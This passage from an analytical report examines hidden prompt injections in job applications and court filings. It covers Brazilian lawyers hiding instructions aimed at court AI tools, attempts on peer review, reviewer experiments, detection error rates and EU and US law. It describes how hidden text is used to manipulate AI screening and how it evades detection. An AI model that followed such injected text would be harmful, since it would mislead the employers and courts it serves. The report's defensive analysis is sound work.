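The hidden text did not change the result. The defendant never responded to the claim, so the lawyers' client won by default, and the judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings. The court's AI may not have been the target. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) points out that the instruction could have affected an AI tool used by the other side, which would normally challenge the documents. The lawyers said they wanted to protect their client from AI, according to Correio Braziliense's *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (2026).

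In other cases, people found the text without help from the court's software. In Ibirité, Minas Gerais, a bank's lawyers found a hidden command in a 20-page appeal against their client and told the judge. Tom's Hardware describes a separate case in which a court clerk noticed unusual spacing in a filing. Hiring has no equivalent of the opposing lawyers, because applicants would have reason to look for hidden text in rivals' résumés but never see them.

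Hidden text can also go unnoticed for months. In May 2026, a São Paulo court found white text hidden in a petition from 2025, so the text had been in the file for at least four months. The court attributes the discovery to "adequate and supervised" use of its AI tools, Correio Braziliense reports. That explanation doesn't show whether a tool detected the text directly or produced an answer that made someone suspicious.

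Brazil's Supreme Court has found at least two cases of prompt injection. Its technology office discovered the first and informed Justice Cristiano Zanin's office, which said it does not use AI to analyse cases or justify decisions, according to Veja's *Supremo descobre primeira tentativa de fraude com IA, multa advogado*. If so, the injected text had no AI verdict to change. The second involved a petition with an instruction hidden in its header, which was detected by Maria Shield, a security module in the court's AI platform, according to Estado de Minas. The court fined the lawyer even though he said a colleague had written the document he filed, according to Agência Brasil's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026). A job applicant who used a template without knowing it contained hidden text could give a similar explanation.

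### Cases that the courts had already decided

The cases most likely to involve a changed verdict come from the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional matters. In May 2026, a group of lawyers reported signs of hidden commands in 11 criminal cases that the court had already decided, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026). The court's technical staff had also found petitions in its archive that contained hidden commands, according to Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026).

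Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) says that safeguards in its AI system, STJ Logos, neutralised the hidden commands. This is plausible, and the court could test it by comparing the system's outputs with and without the hidden text. A difference would not prove that the court's decision had changed, because Brazilian rules require a person to review AI output and prohibit fully automated judicial decisions.

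The STJ later searched its filings more systematically. Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, reports that software scanned nearly six million filings and flagged 116, and that people confirmed hidden commands in 40 of them. Precision was therefore about 34%, and reviewers had only 116 filings to check. The confirmed rate was about one filing in 150,000, compared with one résumé in 1,400 containing instructions in the hireEZ data. Lawyers may be more cautious because they sign their filings and risk a fine, but the scan may also have missed far more hidden commands than it found. Separating these explanations would require checking the unflagged filings.

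Apart from the unclear São Paulo case, none of these discoveries is known to have started with a suspicious AI verdict. In most of them, software or a person noticed something odd about the document. But the reported cases overrepresent injections that document checks can catch, because a court that finds white text can publish it as evidence, while a verdict changed by text that nobody found looks like any other verdict. The cases therefore don't show that output checks would have failed.

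### Hidden instructions in papers sent for peer review

Scientific publishing has the same weakness, because authors supply the documents that reviewers judge. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from 2025 in which authors used prompt injection to try to manipulate peer review. They class it among a few isolated reports, which show that people make such attempts but not how often or with what effect. Chen also names paper-review systems at academic conferences as a possible target.

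Peer review has one advantage over résumé screening because several people usually assess the same paper. An editor can compare a review from someone who relied on an AI tool with reviews from people who did not. An enthusiastic review alongside two critical ones would justify a closer look, but it would be weak evidence of manipulation because honest reviewers often disagree. The comparison could also miss an injection if every reviewer used an AI tool, since the injection could affect all of them.

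### Records needed to measure output checks

The hireEZ study and the STJ scan report figures for searches of documents. Neither measures how many manipulated verdicts an output check catches or how long people spend reviewing its flags. An employer, vendor or auditor could publish both measurements if it kept the following records.

| Figure | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Share of injections that succeed | Verdicts from repeated runs with and without the injected text |
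| Catch rate | The output check's result for each successful injection, including those found by auditing unflagged verdicts |
| False alarm rate | Reviewers' findings on every flag, and the total number of unmanipulated verdicts |
| Review hours | The time spent on each flagged case, including any second review |
| Harm prevented | The verdict before review, the final decision and any change to other applicants' places |

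The president of Brazil's STJ has ordered staff to certify injection attempts in the case files. The Brazilian judiciary's national AI committee, CNIAJ (2026), has considered recommending output filtering, audits and traceability. A legal note on Mondaq advises US employers to test screening tools regularly for manipulated outcomes and to keep records in case someone challenges a hiring decision.

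hireEZ could answer part of the question with the résumés it already has. It could take the 139 or so that appear to contain instructions, remove any false alarms, and run each one through an offline copy of a screening system with and without the hidden text. This would not affect any live application, which was the main ethical objection to testing the attacks in production. With about 139 cases, the estimated success rate would be accurate to within roughly eight percentage points. The same runs would provide a set of successful injections written by real applicants, on which hireEZ could then test an output guardrail.

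## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

A flag stops a manipulated verdict only if the reviewer disagrees with the verdict. The worked example assumed that reviewers recognise 60% of flagged manipulations (*h* = 60%). Three experiments in which people judged résumés with an AI's advice help to show whether that is realistic, though they studied bias and ordinary errors. None used injected text or told participants that a particular recommendation was suspect.

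### Résumé reviewers with a racially biased model

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 online participants in the United States to choose applicants for 16 occupations. The study concerns racial bias, not prompt injection. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control what it recommended.

In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three applicants to interview. Four applicants were about equally qualified. Two of them were White and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic, as shown by their names and the societies they belonged to. The fifth résumé was written for a different job. Participants who didn't pick the fifth applicant had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often each group got two of the three places.

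There were six conditions: no AI, a neutral AI, and four kinds of biased AI. The bias was either moderate, copying rates measured in real language models, or severe, where the AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. It either matched common stereotypes about race and status or reversed them. These are the estimates for high-status jobs:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants did |
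|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no preference on their own, but when the AI showed one, they copied it almost exactly. They measurably resisted only severe bias, and still followed it about 90% of the time, or about 85% for low-status jobs.

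Taking an implicit association test before choosing applicants seemed to help. The test is a sorting exercise that measures unconscious links, in this case between race and status. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype. The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but no comparison between individual groups was significant. The significant result also did not involve the AI's recommendations, so the test may have changed whom people preferred without making them less inclined to follow the AI.

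Doubting the AI gave participants little protection. In an exploratory analysis, those who called the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. They seem to have noticed and discounted only the kind of bias they expected. If this holds for injections, a recruiter warned about invented skills could still accept a flattering argument.

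The four main applicants were equally good, so following the AI in any single scenario was not a mistake, and the bias only became visible across many choices. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that people miss 90% of errors. The closest parallel is an injection that ranks one of several equally qualified applicants above the others, where nothing on the page contradicts the ranking.

Participants in the study picked the applicant whose résumé was written for a different job in 345 of 2,300 scenarios, or 15%, although the AI never recommended that person. Wilson and colleagues dropped those scenarios from the analysis, but they are better evidence about attention than the previous figure. A hurried reader can evidently let an unqualified applicant through even when the AI hasn't recommended them.

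### Advice that is clearly right or wrong

Measuring how often people catch an actual error requires a different design. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments with 1,403 students and HR employees in total. Participants checked 16 two-page résumés against a list of criteria for a quality manager's job. Half of the applicants met the criteria and half did not, so every decision was either right or wrong. Most participants also received advice on each applicant, and a quarter of that advice was wrong.

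| Participants and conditions | Correct with no advice | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 45 seconds per résumé | 68% | 73% | 58% |
| HR employees, 45 seconds | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| Students, 60 seconds, some shown highlighted words | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| Students, no time limit, some shown highlighted words | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Students, some shown charts | 72% | 77% | 63% |

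In the first two experiments, some participants were told that the advice came from a colleague instead of an AI. This made little difference.

People rejected wrong advice 56% to 63% of the time. This is close to an *h* of 0.6 partly because the task had only two possible answers, so random guessing would reject half of the wrong advice. People who received no advice got 68% to 73% of the decisions right, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points. In a real queue, a reviewer who isn't looking closely will probably clear the case, so *h* could fall well below one half.

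The HR employees, who had worked in the field for about three years on average, did no better than the students. Participants who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as those who followed correct advice rated theirs. The first group had not noticed anything wrong, so an employer can't count on reviewers to ask for a second opinion when they need one.

Explanations didn't significantly reduce reliance on wrong advice in experiments by Cecil and colleagues, who had expected them to help people spot errors. In two experiments, some participants saw the words that had supposedly influenced the AI highlighted in darker colours. The highlighting didn't significantly reduce reliance on wrong advice even without a time limit. In another experiment, some participants saw a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant met it and red if not. This let them do the consistency check described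 earlier by eye: if every bar was green and the AI still called the applicant unsuitable, the advice had to be suspect. The bars made people more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong, but not more accurate. A program that compares the findings with the employer's rule doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing the mismatch.

Participants knew that their choices had no real consequences, which may have made them less careful than a recruiter would be. The explanations used colours and bars, and a fluent paragraph from a language model might influence people differently.

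### Professional recruiters who knew the error rate

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested what happens when recruiters know how often the AI is wrong. He hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each assessed 44 applicants for a software job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either with no AI or with one that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. He told them what accuracy to expect and gave them eight practice cases with feedback.

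Recruiters with either imperfect AI were more accurate on average than those with none. But the group with the 75% model did better than the group with the 85% model, spent longer on each application, and followed the AI less often. The difference in accuracy between these two groups was statistically significant only when the scoring accounted for how confident recruiters were in each decision, not when it simply counted right and wrong answers.

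His explanation is a small model of effort. Suppose the AI's advice leaves a recruiter thinking that an applicant is suitable with probability *P*. Checking carefully guarantees the right decision but costs the recruiter *C*, measured as a fraction of what a right decision is worth to them. Checking is worthwhile only when

*C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C*.

Let *C* be 0.1. A recruiter who is 80% sure of a mediocre AI's advice checks it and gets the answer right. A recruiter who is 94% sure of a better AI's advice accepts it and is wrong 6% of the time. Both behave sensibly, but the recruiter with the better AI makes more errors.

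A general warning that "the AI can make mistakes" looks weak, because what matters is how likely the recruiter thinks a mistake is in the case at hand. Very few verdicts are manipulated, so a recruiter reading ordinary shortlist recommendations has almost no reason to check for manipulation. A flag should make an error seem more likely to the recruiter, but only to the extent that past flags were correct.

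More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the 75% model and worse with the 85% model. They were more willing to go against the AI's advice, which helps only if the advice is often wrong. Accuracy was about the same in the first and second halves of the scored cases, although recruiters spent less time on the later ones. This is mildly reassuring about fatigue, though the whole job lasted only an hour.

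Dell'Acqua concludes that employers may sometimes get better results from a less accurate AI, or from one designed to keep people engaged. But choosing a weaker model would be a poor defence against injection, because in Akdemir and Levy's tests only the smallest model still followed injected text under its best prompt.

### Judging before seeing the model's view

Asking reviewers to record their findings before they see the verdict is meant to avoid this pull towards the AI's answer, but these experiments don't test it properly. Wilson and colleagues always put the scenario without AI first, and participants still followed biased recommendations in later scenarios. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also began with four unaided assessments, but of different applicants from those they later assessed with AI. In both studies, people still relied on advice after practising on their own.

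Even a reviewer who has already judged the same file may change that judgment after seeing the model's advice. Cecil and colleagues cite earlier research in which advice changed decisions that people had already made, apparently without their intending it. The advice becomes an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little, and it directs their attention to whatever agrees with it. Saving the reviewer's findings before showing them the model's reasons would at least record their initial view. An employer could then require the reviewer to support any later change with a passage from the résumé.

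### Why a mostly innocent queue lowers detection

In the experiments with clear right answers, imperfect advice was wrong in 15% to 25% of cases. In the worked example, with a false alarm rate of 1%, only one flag in 26 marks a real manipulation. When real manipulations are this rare among flags, *h* can fall because the reviewer wants more evidence before calling a case manipulated, or because the reviewer stops looking at the evidence.

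Signal detection theory, a standard way of describing decisions under uncertainty, accounts for the first. Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each case looks. For honest cases, the impressions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For manipulated ones, the mean is *d*, so a larger *d* means clearer evidence. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should call a case manipulated when the impression exceeds

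*c = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − p)/p]*,

where *p* is the share of flagged cases that really are manipulated. As *p* falls, *c* rises, and more manipulations fall short of it.

| Share of flags that are real | Recognised when evidence is moderately clear (*d* = 2) | Recognised when evidence is very clear (*d* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 98% |
| 1 in 4 | 67% | 96% |
| 1 in 11 | 44% | 92% |
| 1 in 26 | 27% | 88% |
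| 1 in 126 | 8% | 79% |

These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured on recruiters, but they show how a reviewer who does well in a balanced test could do badly at work without becoming careless. When one case in 26 is real, moving from moderately clear to very clear evidence more than triples the share of real cases that the reviewer recognises. The side-by-side view of the page and the extracted text might make the evidence of hidden text that much clearer.

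Telling reviewers to be more suspicious is less attractive. If the reviewer with moderately clear evidence treated a miss as 25 times as bad as a false accusation, the share of manipulators recognised would go back up to 84%. But the reviewer would wrongly judge about 16 of the 100 honest applicants in the queue to be manipulators, while catching three or four real ones.

The second problem, dismissing alerts unread, fits Dell'Acqua's model of effort. With *C* at 0.1, a reviewer has reason to look closely only if at least one flag in ten is real. In the worked example, 9% of flags were real at the lowest false alarm rate and 4% at the middle one, so this reviewer would clear every flag and be right more than nine times in ten. The employer's threshold for a worthwhile review was about 2%. When between 2% and 10% of flags are real, reviewing them is therefore worthwhile for the employer but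 not for the reviewer, and telling reviewers to check flags properly will not change that. Paying them for the manipulations they find might, but it would also reward them for reporting ones that aren't there.

Adding known manipulations to the queue helps with both problems. If an employer mixes 20 of them, unlabelled, into the 104 flags, the share of flags that are manipulations rises from 4% to 19%, which is enough to make checking worthwhile for this reviewer. When the evidence is moderately clear, the reviewer recognises 61% of manipulations, up from 27%. However, the review takes two more hours, and the reviewer wrongly judges about four honest applicants, compared with fewer than one before. The method works only while reviewers can't tell the planted cases from the rest.

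How far findings from other jobs apply depends on the reviewer's task. A radiologist or an airport security officer has to search a whole image and decide when to stop. A recruiter looking at highlighted hidden text knows where to look, so rarity should matter less. An instruction in ordinary visible type will not be highlighted, so the recruiter has to read the whole page to find it, which is much closer to the radiologist's task.

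Alerts in hospitals and security teams often interrupt other work, and staff can silence or ignore them. A recruiter cannot ignore a flag indefinitely, because the application stays on hold. But they can still clear the flag in five seconds, and a hiring deadline gives them a reason to rush.

### Invented facts and persuasive arguments

Wirth expects a reviewer comparing the recommendation with the CV to notice invented skills, but thinks the reviewer might agree with the argument that the supermarket cashier would fit in well. He didn't test either prediction on reviewers.

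The experiments support only part of that view. A reviewer can check whether a skill is invented by looking for it on the page. But participants in the experiments by Cecil and colleagues had the page, a list of criteria and, in one version, unlimited time, and still followed 37% to 44% of the wrong advice. They recorded a single answer for each applicant, "suitable" or "unsuitable". Asking for a separate finding and a supporting passage on each requirement would make the check harder to skip, though the experiments did not test this.

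The same procedure would also protect against many persuasive arguments. A reviewer who has to fill in "master's degree or doctorate" for the cashier does not have to judge the argument about fit.

An argument about an applicant who meets every requirement is harder to check, because whether she should rank first or fifth is a judgment of merit that no passage in her application can settle. Participants faced a similar choice in the study by Wilson and colleagues, where people followed the AI most closely when the applicants were equally good. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that judgments of merit are easier to sway than judgments of fact, but the difference in their results is in the expected direction.

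Reading the model's argument more carefully is unlikely to help in these cases, since the argument may contain nothing false. It is better to have someone who has seen neither the argument nor the ranking compare the applicants. If the injected text is visible, that person needs a copy of the résumé without it, because a sentence of praise can influence a human reader too. If the new ranking differs, the employer could use it, though the difference would not prove manipulation.

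### Whether human oversight gives false assurance

Some researchers think that requiring a person to review AI decisions can do harm by making a flawed system look safe. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which draws on the experiment with biased recommendations, argues that policies requiring human review fall short because people cannot adequately identify and correct the bias. If the reviewer follows the model, the decision is the same as it would be without a reviewer, but it now has a person's approval. Wilson and colleagues add that systems with a human reviewer often get less scrutiny than fully automated ones. They also cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, so most employers may be relying on this safeguard.

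In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), study co-author Aylin Caliskan says she does not want to put all the responsibility on the people using AI. She wants developers to reduce the bias in their systems and governments to set policy. By the same reasoning, a recruiter with six minutes and a plausible recommendation should not carry the risk created by a model that follows instructions in résumés.

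Reviewers in all three experiments gave the AI too much weight, even though the reviews had some of the features of good design that failed reviews are usually said to lack. Roy and colleagues' conditions for review are source evidence, a defined task and authority to act. None of these was sufficient on its own, and neither was ample time. Participants in all three experiments had the applications in front of them and made the final choice themselves. Cecil's participants also had a precise list of criteria, and some had unlimited time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were experienced, paid for accuracy and told how often the AI would be wrong.

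But participants in the experiments also lacked the information an escalation rule would give them about which cases to doubt and why. Wrong advice looked exactly like right advice. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on biased hiring recommendations once they noticed the bias. A flag that reads "this skill does not appear on the page" could have a similar effect by pointing to the problem, but it would have to work on reviewers who have learned from experience that most flags are false.

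*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters searching on their own produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI matching alone. More deliberation was associated with fairer results. These recruiters were making their own selections, though, which is a different task from overruling a recommendation a model has already made.

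Neither side of the dispute recommends removing people. Wilson and colleagues want to keep them for their flexibility and accountability, and argue for testing the person and the AI as one system. On current evidence, the critics are right that naming a reviewer shows very little about how many wrong verdicts get corrected. The defenders have a plausible design but haven't shown that it works. Roy and colleagues themselves leave open whether better records help reviewers detect and correct failures, and suggest field studies of defined checking tasks and separate records of exceptions.

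A direct test would give recruiters flagged verdicts, some of them changed by real injections, and randomly vary what the recruiters see and in what order. The main difficulty is the number of reviews required. To tell a design with *h* at 0.6 from one with *h* at 0.4, researchers would need roughly 100 manipulated cases in each group. If half the flags were real, each group would need 200 reviews, or 20 hours at six minutes each. If one in 26 were real, which is more realistic, each group would need 2,600 reviews, or 260 hours. The actual number would be somewhat higher because decisions by the same recruiter tend to be alike.

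## Legal rules and fairness evidence on flagged applicants

When manipulated verdicts are rare, most flagged applicants are honest. Suppose Leila applies for the stock analyst job described earlier. She meets all four requirements, and the model shortlists her. She made her résumé from a template whose designer left a sample list of skills in white text behind the header, and she has never noticed it. The model quotes that list, rather than her job history, as evidence that she meets the Tableau requirement. The evidence check cannot find the quote on the visible page, so it flags the verdict.

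If the employer treats the flag as proof, Leila gets a rejection email with no explanation. She then sends the same file to the next employer, whose software may flag it too. If the employer holds her application for review, the interview list may fill up while she waits. Even a quick review can harm her. A reviewer who has just read "possible manipulation" may mistake an ordinary career gap for a lie, and a note left in the applicant tracking system could affect her later applications.

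### Innocent reasons for a flag

Harmless features of the file cause many false positives. Zhang and colleagues found that watermarks, decorative text, and headers and footers with unusual formatting had set off their detector. Scanned résumés are another likely source, because scanning software often places an invisible layer of searchable text over the picture of the page, and a detector that looks for invisible text may flag the whole layer. Accessible documents can also contain image descriptions that don't appear on the page but that screen readers read aloud to blind users.

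An applicant's language can also cause a false flag. Barach's detector flags any word that mixes Latin letters with another alphabet, because attackers use lookalike letters to evade filters. A Ukrainian applicant who switches keyboards in the middle of a word can produce the same mixture by accident. The detector also flags invisible formatting characters, but Persian spelling uses one to separate letters within a word, Arabic and Hebrew text sometimes needs others to set the reading direction, and word processors use soft hyphens to mark possible line breaks.

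Barach combines such findings into a risk score that is supposed to stop weak signals from adding up to a serious accusation. The strongest finding counts in full and each later one counts for half. For *n* findings of equal weight *w*, his formula gives

*risk = 1 − (1 − w)(1 − w/2)ⁿ⁻¹*.

Suppose each invisible character has a weight of 0.2. Three of them give a risk of 0.35, above the 0.30 threshold for "suspicious", and eleven give 0.72, above the 0.70 threshold for "malicious". Enough weak signals can therefore put a résumé in the top category. This might happen to a résumé whose page headers repeat a Persian name that contains one, if the software counts each character separately.

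Other flags come from the applicant's career. A program that searches for "master's degree" may not accept a German *Diplom*, and a statistical baseline tends to flag career changers. These applicants' files contain no injected instructions, so a reviewer who looks only for hidden text will find nothing and may not realise that the check was at fault.

### Whether false alarms fall unevenly

Barach expects false alarms to affect some applicants more than others, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates an applicant can get. This is plausible, but he did not measure it. None of the résumé studies in the earlier sections reports false alarm rates by race, sex, disability or first language.

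The closest figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who compared how often their detector flagged different groups. In the matching data, it flagged 1.29% of applicants in Asia, 1.23% in Europe and 1.01% in North America. It flagged 1.26% of people with a master's degree and 1.07% of those with a bachelor's. The researchers treat these as differences in how often applicants manipulate their résumés, though they advise caution about the geographic ones. But some of the flags were false, and they did not estimate precision for each group.

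False alarms alone probably don't explain the regional gap. The detector's average false alarm rate was about 0.18%, and the gap between Asia and North America was 0.28 percentage points. For false alarms to account for the whole gap, the rate in Asia would have to exceed the rate in North America by 0.28 points, which is more than the average rate itself. Uneven false alarms could still explain part of the gap. The researchers' hand check found 40 false alarms for this detector. Sorting them by region would be a first step in testing this, though the numbers would be small.

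A detector can be far less accurate for one group than for another, as tests of AI-text detectors show. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports a test of seven such detectors. They wrongly classified more than half of a set of English essays by non-native writers as AI-generated, but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. Making the non-native writers' vocabulary sound more native reduced the errors, and simplifying the American essays increased them.

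*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native writers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native writers, the reverse of the pattern in English. Many AI-text detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, so a bias found in one language may not exist in another. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that subject matter and personal habits may also explain some of the difference between groups. Injection detectors look for hidden text and instructions rather than predictable prose, so the error rates of AI-text detectors don't apply to them.

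*Style as a Confound* compares the same document before and after professional editing. An employer could use a similar method, changing one feature of a clean résumé at a time, such as the template, the alphabet used for a name or the country of a degree, and counting how often the flag changes. It would also need false alarm rates for real applicants. To distinguish a false alarm rate of 1% in one group from 2% in another, it would need roughly 2,300 clean résumés from each.

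Such a study requires information about applicants' ethnicity or disability, and EU law tightly restricts the use of this information. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, makes such studies somewhat easier. It lets organisations that use high-risk AI systems, not only those that supply them, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards.

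### Rejecting, reviewing or rescoring

An employer can respond to a flag in three main ways.

| Response | Effect on Leila | Effect on an applicant who hid an instruction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rejection | She loses the job because of her template | The applicant is out | Every false alarm becomes a rejection |
| Human review | She waits, and proceeds if the reviewer recognises the cause | The applicant is out if the reviewer recognises the manipulation | It depends on the reviewer's time and skill |
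| Rescoring the cleaned résumé | The model judges what is on her page | The hidden text no longer helps | Visible injections survive, and cleaning can remove genuine text |

Automatically rejecting flagged applicants is the hardest option to defend. At the middle false alarm rate in the worked example, it would reject 100 honest applicants to stop four manipulated verdicts. Barach's software lets employers reject flagged files outright, but he recommends sending them to a person along with the evidence.

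Rescoring removes the white text, runs the model again and uses the new verdict, so nobody has to decide whether Leila is honest. Her visible job history still supports the Tableau requirement, so she should stay on the shortlist. An applicant who needed the hidden text to pass would drop out because of missing qualifications.

Cleaning can go wrong. If it deletes the invisible text layer of a scanned résumé, the model may receive an almost empty file and give it a low score, so the system should read the text from the image of the page. Barach's software also leaves a marker wherever it removes an instruction, which helps an auditor but might prejudice the model that rescores the résumé. There may be nothing to clean if the flag came from an odd score rather than from identifiable text.

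The two milder responses work well together. The system can rescore first and send the case to a person if the two verdicts differ, the cleaned file has lost a lot of text, or the new verdict is a rejection. The reviewer then sees fewer cases, and software alone never rejects a flagged applicant. Cleaning every résumé before the first score would be fairer still, because flagged applicants would go through the same process as everyone else.

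### The case for rejecting proven deception

Cleaning alone gives applicants no reason to stop trying. Let *x* be the chance that the employer catches an injection, *y* the chance that an uncaught one works, *B* the benefit to the applicant if it works, and *L* the loss if the employer catches it. An applicant who cares only about the outcome will try when

*(1 − x)yB > xL*.

If the employer only removes the text, *L* is zero and an attempt is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of working. Rejection raises *L* for an applicant who might have got the job honestly, but it does little to deter someone who had no honest chance and so loses nothing. Deterring that person would take a wider penalty, such as a ban on future applications, which would also make a wrongful accusation much more damaging.

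Aside from deterrence, an employer may reasonably reject someone who invented a qualification and hid it from human readers, particularly for a job that involves handling money or records. Honest applicants also have a legitimate complaint if someone who tried to cheat them out of an interview is still considered for the job.

These arguments apply only if the applicant meant to deceive, and a flag doesn't establish that. Zhang and colleagues checked flags by hand, but the résumés were anonymised and they could not ask the applicants, so they had to judge intent from the file. The file is good evidence of what the text was for but much weaker evidence of who put it there. The same check could wrongly count Leila's hidden list of skills as deliberate.

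Before rejecting someone for deception, an employer should have the original upload, so that it can rule out its own file converter as the source of the hidden text, and some evidence connecting the applicant to that text. Hidden text that names the employer or copies its job advert is unlikely to be left over from a template, although a résumé-writing service could have added it. For data injection, the employer also needs to know whether the claims are false, since hiding a true list of skills is less serious. In Mintz's *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace*, a podcast for employers, the lawyer Kevin Kim recommends background checks, in-person interviews and credential checks. These can show that a claim is false but not who hid it. The employer should also let the applicant explain before it decides.

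An employer needs much less evidence to send an application to human review, because doing so doesn't accuse the applicant of anything. A specific reason to doubt the verdict is enough. An employer that can't establish intent can still reject an applicant who fails the requirements on the cleaned résumé, and should record that failure as the reason.

### When EU law treats a score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An explanatory recital in the GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so it is reasonably settled that Article 22 covers software that rejects job applicants on its own.

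The law is less obvious when software produces a score and a person formally makes the decision. In the leading case, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the credit scores of a German company, SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

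The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had counted as making a decision, the woman could not have demanded that SCHUFA explain the score, and the lender generally would not have had an explanation to give. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Leila could use those rights to explain her template.

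The same reasoning probably applies to a hiring vendor whose scores largely determine whom an employer rejects, but this is an interpretation, because the Court's case was about credit. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's account that lenders refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The Court set no percentage, so a hiring case would depend on evidence of how often the employer follows the score. The vendor could be liable too. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency must comply, not just the lender.

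An applicant could extend the argument to the flag if an employer rejects nearly everyone its software flags, because the flag then plays much the same role as SCHUFA's score. It is harder to argue that the flag significantly affects the applicant if it leads only to a prompt, genuine review. The Court has not settled either point.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its duties for such systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new date covers employment, among other fields.

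Three articles matter most here. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a person can interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its output by exploiting its weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make the model err.

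An applicant's hidden instruction fits the kind of attack described in Article 15 well, although the article does not name prompt injection. An output guardrail and an escalation rule are plausible ways to meet the duty to detect and respond to such attacks, but the Act does not prescribe either. The Act also does not specify how long a reviewer should spend on a case. An employer that allows 30 seconds for each flag may have failed to give the reviewer enough support, though this is also an interpretation.

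Even after 2027, these duties will apply to a system already in use before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant change. Many employers will replace it within a year or two, so the answer will affect a large number of systems.

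### US state and city rules

US rules on automated hiring deal mainly with discrimination and notice to applicants, and few address the quality of human review.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, but the city's rules define this narrowly, so an employer whose recruiters give the score little weight may not be covered.

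The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, so it could easily miss uneven false alarms. Suppose a tool would select 10% of applicants from each of two groups, but the employer automatically rejects anyone flagged, and false alarms affect 1% of the first group and 5% of the second. The selection rates become 9.9% and 9.5%. Their ratio of 0.96 looks almost equal, although members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected because of a false alarm.

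Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell applicants when they use it in hiring. A flag that wrongly excludes more people of one ethnicity could break that law even if nobody intended to discriminate. A narrower Texas law, passed in 2025, took effect the same month. It prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone is not enough to prove a violation.

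California's civil rights regulations have applied state discrimination law to automated hiring systems since October 2025, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years. The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover larger businesses, which must comply from January 2027. These privacy regulations come closest to defining a proper review, because human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

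Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that included a right to appeal to a person, but the legislature later postponed it. Employers there need to check which version applies and when it takes effect.

### Approving every flag without examining it

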